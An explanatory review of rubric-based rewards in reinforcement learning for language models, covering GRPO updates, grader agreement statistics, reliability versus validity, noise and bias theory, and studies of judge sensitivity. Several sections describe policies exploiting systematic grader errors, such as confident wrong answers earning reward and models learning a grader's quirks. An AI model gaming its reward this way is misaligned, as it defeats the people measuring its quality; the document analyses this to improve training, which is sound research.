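# Whether consistent grading makes rubric rewards better training targets for language models

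## How rubric rewards work and what grader consistency means

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then shape its behavior with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model in training is called the policy. For mathematics and code, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. No such program exists for a question like how to treat a patient with a given set of blood results, where a good answer has to be correct, safe, reasonably complete and readable.

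For questions of that sort, developers long relied on reward models, networks trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A reward model returns one number and no reasons. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes how judging gradually became more explicit. Researchers began prompting general-purpose language models to judge responses, the prompts grew more detailed, and eventually each question came with its own list of criteria. This list is called a rubric, and its criteria usually carry weights. A second language model, called the grader, judge or verifier, checks each response against the rubric, and the combined result is the rubric reward.

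One argument for rubric rewards is that graders apply explicit criteria consistently. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave the method its usual name, lists this as an advantage. But a grader can consistently reward the wrong thing, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever earns reward. So whether consistent grading predicts a better model after training is an open question.

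### One training step

For example, one prompt in the training data that Gunjal and colleagues released describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. Four of the rubric's seven criteria are enough here, including one with a negative weight because it describes a fault.

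The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt; the runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used eight. The grader then receives the prompt, one response and one criterion, and returns 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. After it has done this for every criterion, a formula turns the verdicts into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form that allows negative weights:

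$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the grader's verdict. A response earns the weight of each good property it has and of each fault it avoids, and dividing by the total keeps the reward between 0 and 1. If all the weights are positive, the formula reduces to the weighted average that Gunjal and colleagues used.

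The last step is the update. Most of this literature uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to predict how much reward a response should get. GRPO drops that network and uses the other responses to the same prompt as the yardstick. Each response gets an advantage, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

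$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

With three responses to the bicarbonate question, the numbers come out like this.

| Criterion (weight) | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why only a partial correction (4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
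| Leaves out the risks of overcorrection (−1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | 15/15 = 1.00 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Advantage | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |

The update makes A more likely and B less likely, and leaves the probability of C roughly unchanged. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, so the update doesn't single out the sentences that raised A's score. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy, and can also penalize drift from a reference model, but neither term affects the comparison between responses.

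Suppose the grader makes one mistake, wrongly returning 1 for the formula when response C only mentions the patient's base deficit. C's reward rises to 1.00, and the three advantages become +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. Training now reinforces skipping the calculation as strongly as doing it. If the grader gave all three responses the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. The reward spread, which is how far rewards differ among responses to one prompt, therefore matters as much as their level.

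A model does the grading because there is so much of it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* trained partly on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with roughly ten criteria per conversation, in batches of 120 prompts with eight responses each. Each batch therefore required about ten thousand verdicts.

As a shortcut, some runs give the grader the whole rubric at once and have it weigh the criteria itself and return a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) also train this way in *Judging the Judges*. This loses part of the appeal of rubrics, because there are no verdicts on individual criteria to inspect.

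### Three kinds of agreement

"Consistent" can mean at least three different things when people say it of a grader.

*Repeat agreement* is how often a grader gives the same verdict when asked again about the same response and criterion. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the grader marked 556 rubric items three times each and gave 553 of them the same label every time. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, regrades 52 submissions four times each because a submission passes only if every relevant item passes, so one changed verdict can change the outcome.

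*Inter-grader agreement* is how often different graders give the same verdict on the same response and criterion.

*Reference agreement* is how often a grader matches human experts, or a panel of stronger models used in their place. The *Continual Learning Exam* grader matched human labels on 96.86% of 732 items. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies, which they call a stronger reference rather than ground truth.

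High agreement of one kind doesn't imply high agreement of another. A grader that returned "met" for everything would have perfect repeat agreement, and two graders with the same blind spot will agree with each other while both disagree with a physician. Repeat agreement also depends partly on temperature, a parameter that controls how randomly a language model picks its output. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) sets its grader's temperature to 0.1 to reduce random variation in the reward. This is sensible but helps less than it seems to. If a grader would return the wrong verdict on some response six times in ten, a temperature near zero makes it return the wrong verdict nearly every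 time, so repeat agreement rises while accuracy on that response falls.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It misleads when most verdicts are the same, which is common with rubrics. Suppose an expert marks 90 of 100 criteria "met" and 10 "not met". Grader P marks all 100 "met". Grader Q correctly marks 8 of the 10 failures "not met" but wrongly marks 8 of the 90 successes the same way. Both agree with the expert 90% of the time.

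Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each side handed out its verdicts at random in its usual proportions. For P, chance agreement is already 0.90, so kappa is 0. For Q, which returns "met" 84 times, it is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772, and kappa is 0.56.

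Macro-F1 addresses the same problem differently. For each verdict it computes an F1 score, $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ counts the cases in which grader and expert both gave that verdict, $FP$ those in which only the grader did, and $FN$ those in which only the expert did. It then averages the two scores with equal weight, however common each verdict is.

| | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | F1 "met" | F1 "not met" | Macro-F1 |
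|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader P | 90% | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Grader Q | 90% | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Only Q would give GRPO a training signal. GRPO relies on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and P gives all of those responses the same reward, even though it has 90% agreement with the reference and perfect agreement across repeated gradings.

*LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, reports macro-F1 because of this imbalance, following HealthBench, whose grader reached a macro-F1 of about 0.71 against physicians. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for writing questions and rubrics together, reports kappa because responses fail nearly all criteria of one type, which inflates raw agreement on those criteria. Kappa can also mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked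 whether 100 edited texts contained the intended change. One answered yes every time and the other 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the texts but had a kappa of 0.00. Even careful raters can get a kappa this low when nearly all the texts belong in one category. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the proportion of each verdict.

None of these statistics shows whether a grader tends to give too much credit or too little. That may matter most for training, because a policy can gain reward from undeserved credit, whereas wrongly withheld credit can only reduce its reward. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the candidate graders that Mahmoud and colleagues tested on medical prompts, agreed with the panel on 61.9% of verdicts. It gave credit that the panel would not have given in 37.1% of verdicts, and withheld credit that the panel would have given in only 1.0%.

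### Reliability and validity

Educational testing distinguishes reliability from validity. A test is reliable to the extent that its scores stay the same when another examiner marks the essay, or when the same examiner marks it again a month later. It is valid to the extent that its scores track the quality it is meant to measure. An examiner who marked essays by counting their words would be almost perfectly reliable, even if word count tracked quality poorly. Reliability does limit validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 allows a correlation of at most 0.7. Higher reliability raises that limit but need not raise the correlation itself. Norman and colleagues had language models choose the better of two responses, and tested 16 of them for both test-retest reliability and position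 bias. Two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reliability above 0.95 yet leaned heavily on the order of the responses; Qwen chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds that even a stable judge without such surface biases can fail to react when the quality it should measure changes. Repeat agreement and inter-grader agreement are measures of reliability. Reference agreement is evidence of validity, but only to the extent that the reference is right, and only for the kind of responses on which it was measured.

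### The case for consistency

There is still a good case for a consistent grader, and GRPO strengthens it. Suppose the policy writes three equally good answers to the bicarbonate question, each worth 10/15, and a random grading error on the least important criterion takes a point from one of them. The rewards are now 10/15, 10/15 and 9/15, and the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The marked-down answer gets the same advantage that B got in the earlier miscounted group for leaving out most of the treatment, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the trivial difference in reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this division gives extra weight to prompts whose responses get nearly the same reward. With a noisy grader, noise can account for most of the difference between rewards on those prompts. Some of the compute used to generate and grade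 sixteen responses is then wasted on updates that follow random grading errors.

*WebCoder* (2026), which trains a policy to build web pages and has a vision model grade screenshots of them, measured the grader noise in its own runs. Within groups of responses to the same task, rewards had a standard deviation of 0.078, of which the grader's random variation contributed about 0.008. Real differences between the pages, as this grader scored them, were thus around ten times the noise, and the updates mostly followed those differences. This shows that a grader can be consistent enough for training to follow its preferences closely, but not that those preferences are good. If the grader consistently scored crowded layouts higher, for example, the effect would count toward the 0.078 and not toward the noise.

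People can also audit explicit criteria. When a reward model gives a response 0.62, nobody can say why it lost the other 0.38. A rubric reward of 0.67 breaks down into separate verdicts, and a physician can check each one. If a verdict is wrong, the developer can fix the grader, and if a criterion is bad, someone can rewrite it. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly call rubrics more interpretable and controllable than a single overall rating, but add that a rubric reward is still a proxy for what people want.

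OpenAI had tried much of this before "rubric reward" was a common term. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely and answer harmless ones. Human raters had not judged such replies reliably. In one experiment, some favored replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. The OpenAI team broke the desired behavior into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. A grader model estimated the probability that each was true, and the team added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model. They fitted the weights on synthetic examples and labeled only 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the trained model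 scored 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human feedback and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. When the safety policy changed, the developers could edit a rule instead of collecting new labels. The propositions also described the goal unusually directly, because OpenAI wanted refusals without judgmental language, whereas a medical answer can meet a criterion by mentioning 150 mEq and still be poor.

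### What counts as a better training target

One rubric reward is a better training target than another if it produces a better policy, as judged by evaluators that weren't used in training. The training reward can't show which is better. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares the rubric to a referee whose score is bound to rise during training, whether the policy has improved or has only learned the referee's quirks. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) distinguishes in its title between how well a grader judges and how useful it is for training.

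Evaluators can be independent to different degrees. A stronger grader with the same rubric will catch credit that the training grader gave by mistake, but it can't notice anything the rubric leaves out. For that one needs a rubric-free judgment, an overall assessment by a person or model that does not see the rubric, or else questions with known answers. Four datasets come up again and again:

- HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians.
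- RaR-Medicine is a set of about 20,000 medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, which GPT-4o wrote with reference answers to hand.
- RaR-Science is its counterpart of about 20,000 science prompts, with rubrics by OpenAI's o3-mini.
- GPQA Diamond, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it, holds 198 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

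Training and evaluation are often less separate than the definition requires. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini graded both the responses during training and the finished policies on HealthBench. Liu and colleagues also used it to score HealthBench, and it was one of the five graders they compared. Although the physicians' rubrics were new to the policies in both cases, a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini could have learned what that grader tends to reward and carried some of that advantage into the test. GPQA Diamond avoids this problem because its answers are known in advance, but it tests only whether a policy picks the right option, not whether it can write a good answer.

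## What theory predicts about noise, bias and reward spread

A grader can misjudge a response through bad luck or through a fixed habit, and a single verdict doesn't reveal which. To separate the two, write its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$S = Q(x,y) + B(x,y) + E$$

$Q$ is the true quality of the response. $B$ is systematic error, which the grader repeats every time it scores the response, for example because the response is long. $E$ is random error, which changes from call to call and is zero on average. Averaging $n$ calls does not change $Q$ or $B$, but it divides the standard deviation of $E$ by $\sqrt{n}$.

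*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a chapter from a psychometrics textbook, gives examples of random and systematic error. In the random case, students flip a coin before giving their age, and add a year for heads or subtract one for tails. Each answer is off by a year, but the average of ten is close. In the systematic case, the astronomer Maskelyne fired an assistant whose measurements disagreed with his own, and later researchers found that observers differ consistently in when they record a star's passage. Averaging one observer's timings over a hundred nights doesn't remove that observer's lag.

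### A worked example

Take a concise response with quality 0.70 and a padded one with quality 0.60, and give them to three graders.

The noisy grader is unbiased, but each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference between its two scores is 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.20\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$. The concise response therefore scores higher with probability $\Phi(0.10/0.28) \approx 0.64$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging nine calls per response cuts the standard deviation of the difference to 0.094 and raises the probability to 0.86. The biased grader has no random error but adds 0.15 for padding. The flat grader gives both responses 0.80.

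| Grader | Concise | Padded | Repeats its ranking | Ranks concise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, one call | 0.70 ± 0.20 | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 54% | 64% |
| Noisy, average of nine calls | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 75% | 86% |
| Biased | 0.70 | 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
| Flat | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | never (always a tie) |

The noisy grader has the worst repeat agreement of the three, but it is the only one worth training with. In a GRPO group of just these two responses, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap. With one call per response, the noisy grader scores the concise response higher 64% of the time, which gives it an average advantage of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. That signal is weak but favors the right response, and its effect adds up over many updates. The biased grader gives the concise response −1 every time, and the flat grader gives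 it 0.

Real graders usually have both random error and bias, and averaging repeated calls can then make grading less accurate. Suppose the biased grader also has the noisy grader's random error. With one call, the concise response still wins 43% of the time, because the random error sometimes outweighs the bias. Averaging nine calls lowers that to 30%, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 4%, even though repeat agreement keeps rising.

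Some bias is harmless under GRPO. If a grader takes 0.10 off the score of every response to questions about kidneys, the group mean also drops by 0.10 and the advantages stay the same. Only the part of $B$ that differs between responses to the same prompt can distort the policy's updates. Reference agreement counts both kinds of bias, so harshness on whole topics can lower it much more than a small bonus for padding, even though only the bonus can change the advantages.

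### Why reliability sets a ceiling and no floor

In classical test theory, an examinee's "true score" is the average over endless repetitions of the test. For a grader this average is $T = Q + B$, because only $E$ averages out. The textbook chapter warns that a true score in this sense isn't the truth when errors lean in one direction. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in $T$:

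$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

It also equals the correlation between two independent gradings of the same responses, so a developer can estimate it without knowing the right answers.

The link to validity takes one more step. Random error has nothing to do with quality, so $S$ and $T$ have the same covariance with $Q$, and

$$\mathrm{corr}(S,Q) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(T,Q)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_Q} = \mathrm{corr}(T,Q)\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_S} = \mathrm{corr}(T,Q)\,\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

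The square root of a measure's reliability is a ceiling on its correlation with any other measure, because the correlation between their error-free values can't exceed 1. This ceiling is a special case of the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula in modern notation for two measures that both contain error.

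The formula allows $\mathrm{corr}(T,Q)$ to be low or even negative. If half the responses to a prompt are like the concise one above and half are like the padded one, the biased grader has a reliability of 1 and a correlation with quality of −1. If instead half the responses contain padding, padding is unrelated to quality, and quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, the same grader still has a reliability of 1, but its correlation with quality is 0.8.

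What reliability does measure responds well to averaging. With that same spread of quality, one call to the noisy grader has a reliability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20, which caps its correlation with quality at 0.45. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of $n$ averaged calls from the reliability $\rho_1$ of one:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}$$

Nine calls bring the reliability to 0.69 and the ceiling to 0.83. After that the returns shrink, since raising reliability from 0.80 to 1 lifts the ceiling only from 0.89 to 1. *A standard for test reliability in group research* makes a similar point about psychological studies, and adds that researchers can compensate for an unreliable test by recruiting more subjects. The equivalent in training is to sample more responses or run more updates.

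*Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* proves that the reliability of a randomly assembled test approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives as the test gets longer, no matter how many different things its items measure. By analogy, a rubric with enough criteria can produce reliable totals even if many of the criteria have little to do with what a patient needs.

Inter-grader agreement is a somewhat better guide than repeat agreement because one grader's quirks then count as error, although a bias shared by all the graders still counts as true score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, cites a result by Kohli that nine frontier models serving as judges amount to only about two independent votes.

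### Random errors on yes-or-no rewards

Most theory of noisy grading concerns tasks with a right answer, where the reward is 1 or 0. Suppose a correct response earns the reward with probability TPR (the true-positive rate), a wrong one earns it with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), and nothing else about the response makes a difference. If a share $p$ of the responses is wrong, the mean reward in a large group is $(1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR} + p\,\mathrm{FPR}$. Subtracting this mean and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the expected advantages:

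$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{p\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{(1-p)\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})}{\sigma}$$

Both expected advantages contain the factor $J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$, which statisticians call Youden's index. For example, if half the responses are correct and the grader accepts 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, $J$ is 0.6. The expected advantage is then +0.61 for correct responses and −0.61 for wrong ones, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect grader, so the errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it.

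Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for how the share of wrong responses changes over a training run with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong responses falls toward zero during training. If $J$ is zero, that share stays the same on average, and if $J$ is negative, it grows until nearly all responses are wrong. So as long as $J$ is positive, random errors affect how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. A $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. In coding runs where Rad and colleagues flipped unit-test results at random, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive, barely changed at zero, and collapsed at −0.1.

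In practice, random errors can lower final accuracy too. Training runs have a fixed budget, so slower learning leaves the model less accurate when the run ends. Many runs also penalize drift from a reference model, and Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty the policy settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on $J$.

Two graders with the same $J$ can also lead to different accuracy after training. Rad and colleagues compared two graders at $J = 0.3$. A strict one that rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones led to 16.0% accuracy, while a lenient one that accepted every correct program and 70% of wrong ones led to 14.6%. They link the difference to how fast errors disappear late in training. But by their formula, errors should disappear faster at that stage with the lenient grader, which has no false negatives.

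The early signal is a more likely explanation. At the model's starting accuracy of about 13%, a correct program's expected advantage over a wrong one, $J/\sigma$, is 1.55 under the strict grader and 0.68 under the lenient one. The lenient grader gives many undeserved rewards, which inflate $\sigma$. With only eight responses per group, as in these runs, the figures are closer, about 0.75 and 0.60, because the strict grader rewards no responses in nearly three quarters of the groups. On problems that a policy mostly solves, the order reverses and false negatives do more damage than false positives.

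A rubric reward adds up many yes-or-no verdicts, so the factor applies to each criterion separately. With purely random errors, a criterion of weight $w_k$ contributes on average as if its weight were $w_k J_k$. Suppose that on the bicarbonate question the grader has a $J$ of 0.9 for applying the formula (weight 5) and 0.3 for explaining the partial correction (weight 4), which gives effective weights of 4.5 and 1.2. The physician who wrote the rubric wanted the explanation to count for nearly as much as the formula, but in training it counts for about a quarter as much. The rubric reward is therefore biased toward calculation, even though the errors on each criterion are random. An agreement statistic pooled over all criteria would not reveal this bias.

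### Errors that depend on the response

The factor $J$ rests on the assumption that a grader's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. Gupta and Joshi call these errors random, and they call errors systematic when they depend on another property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that property.

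Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct responses and 10% of the wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.8. If the grader accepts wrong responses at random, the policy should learn well. Now suppose it accepts every wrong response that opens with a confident summary of the guidelines and rejects all other wrong responses. If the confident ones make up 10% of wrong responses, $J$ is still 0.8, so measuring it before training would not distinguish the two cases. But a confident wrong response now earns the reward every time, while a correct one earns it only 90% of the time. At first, training makes both more common and the other wrong responses rarer. Once those other wrong responses are gone, the grader accepts every wrong response that remains, so the false-positive rate is 1 and $J$ is −0.1.

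Averages can hide a milder version of this in ordinary training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied coding runs whose unit tests passed some incorrect programs but, on average, separated correct programs from incorrect ones. Undeserved rewards did not multiply, as the theory predicts for a positive $J$. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs clustered in tasks that an audit could have identified in advance.

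Across their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning. Experiments with planted errors confirm that exploitable false positives can halt progress or make a policy collapse, sometimes from a low initial error rate. Errors that the policy can't trigger, such as wrong answer keys for particular questions, tend to reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. A model that never produces the kind of response that triggers an error can't learn to exploit it. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' equation, a kind of response with zero probability stays at zero. Where errors fall on the quality scale may also matter. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) develops a theory of rubric rewards that gives the most weight to errors among the best responses.

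Some results don't fit the $J$ analysis. Gupta and Joshi discuss *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so that $J$ was zero. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why Qwen improved. One explanation is that the limit on update size amplifies habits the model already has, and another is that the model had seen the test problems before. Either way, a higher benchmark score after training doesn't prove that the grader supplied any information.

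There is no equation for exploitable errors like the one for random errors, and Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field. They suggest starting from work by Everitt and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that a few corrupted states can lead to nearly the worst possible outcome.

### Why accurate rewards can train slowly

The flat grader failed because its rewards didn't differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the less extreme case of a reward model that ranks responses correctly but separates them only slightly. The paper defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Reward variance is the variance of the reward across the current policy's responses to one prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses. Accuracy depends only on the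 order of the rewards, so changing the distances between them without reordering them can change the variance but not the accuracy.

They prove in their first theorem that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Policy gradient methods raise or lower each response's probability according to how far its reward lies from the average, so the changes are tiny when all the rewards are close together. Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient's higher derivatives shrink along with it, which rules out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. The bound holds for improvement in true quality as well as in the training reward.

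A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The accurate model ranks responses correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to everything the policy is likely to write, while the inaccurate one rewards a single excellent response far more than the rest and ranks the others wrongly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable probability for every possible response.

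The third theorem shows that no single reward model is best for training every policy. For example, one reward model might give a high reward only to an excellent response $y$, and another only to a different excellent response $y'$. A policy that sometimes writes $y$ but almost never $y'$ learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes $y'$ but almost never $y$. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy therefore can't identify the best one to train with.

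Accuracy is still desirable. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly, but that accurate ones are usually harder to exploit. Accuracy is also enough for some other uses, such as sampling several finished responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. In that case, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small its reward spread.

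### What Razin and colleagues found in experiments

To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on general instructions. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, served as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. For a sixth, they divided ArmoRM's rewards by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept the ranking of responses to each prompt the same. They put all rewards on the same overall scale before comparing variances.

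| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the shrunken version of ArmoRM improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During roughly the first full pass over the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models beat training on ArmoRM itself. The advantage faded in longer runs because true quality under the imperfect models leveled off sooner and could decline.

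After half a pass over the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was deliberately built to be accurate but have little reward variance, so they are weak evidence of how the two properties trade off among ordinary reward models. In three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlations for variance alone were weaker, at 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39, while those for the combined measure were 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73. The correlations were weakest in the variation where the reward models had similar variances from the start.

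A second set of experiments paired four public reward models with several Pythia and Llama policies, and the best reward model did vary with the policy. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it therefore produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in true quality. High variance speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not it is good.

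On the table's common scale, ArmoRM's variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the variation in its rewards lay between responses to the same prompt. The rest lay between prompts, where it can't help a method that compares responses within a group. A random error with variance 0.1 on this scale would leave ArmoRM with a reliability of 0.91 over all responses but only 0.72 among responses to one prompt. A grader that looks very consistent on a varied benchmark can therefore be much less reliable on the comparisons that GRPO makes.

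GRPO also changes the main argument somewhat, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The experiment with the shrunken rewards used RLOO, which compares each reward with those of the other responses but doesn't do this division. GRPO's division would have restored nearly all of the shrunken differences. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only to repeat the comparison of public reward models. They also tried multiplying rewards by a constant, which didn't change the trends, and they point out that this amplifies the noise in the gradient as well. GRPO's division likewise amplifies a grader's random errors.

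## Studies that measure graders on fixed responses

A grader is easier to study when no policy is learning from it. Researchers take existing responses and test whether the scores change when they edit the response, reword the grader's prompt, switch to another grader, or have the same grader score the same response again.

### Irrelevant edits and real changes in meaning

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* holds the grader constant and edits the response. Its seven graders assess whether a scientific claim goes further than the evidence behind it. For an invented claim such as "The drug may reduce pain in older patients", the verdict should change if "older patients" becomes "all patients" or "may reduce" becomes "reduces", but not if the claim is reordered, reformatted or put in a more formal tone. One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three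 people who didn't know which sentence was the original then judged whether either one claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers kept only edits whose intended effect a majority confirmed, which left 246 changes in meaning and 96 harmless edits.

On average, the graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits (stability) but changed it after only 31.9% of the real changes in meaning (sensitivity). Neither figure means much alone, because a grader could get perfect stability by never changing its verdict, or perfect sensitivity by always changing it. Graders also differ in how large a change it takes to alter their verdict. To compare all seven on equal terms, the researchers had each grader give a numerical score, then converted the scores to verdicts using a separate cut-off for each grader, chosen so that it kept at least 90% of its verdicts after harmless edits.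 They then compared sensitivity.

| Grader | Stability | Sensitivity | Same score when asked again | Usable cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.41 | 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.83 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.96 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.68 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.98 | 2 |
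| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.97 | 6 |

The most sensitive grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the lowest repeat agreement, giving the same score again only 41% of the time even at temperature 0. Harmless edits changed only about 8% of its verdicts, so its sensitivity isn't just noise. It also used a finer scale than most of the others, which makes exact repeats harder. The correlation between repeat agreement and sensitivity is −0.61 across the seven graders but only −0.13 without Haiku, so repeat agreement did little to predict which grader would detect a change in meaning.

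All seven graders were better at noticing edits that widened a claim's scope than edits that made it sound more certain. They caught 38.3% of the first kind and 26.2% of the second. They had the most trouble noticing when a hedge such as "may" had been dropped, catching only 21.0% of those edits. This is worrying for medical answers, because a policy trained on such verdicts would often lose no reward for sounding surer than the evidence allows.

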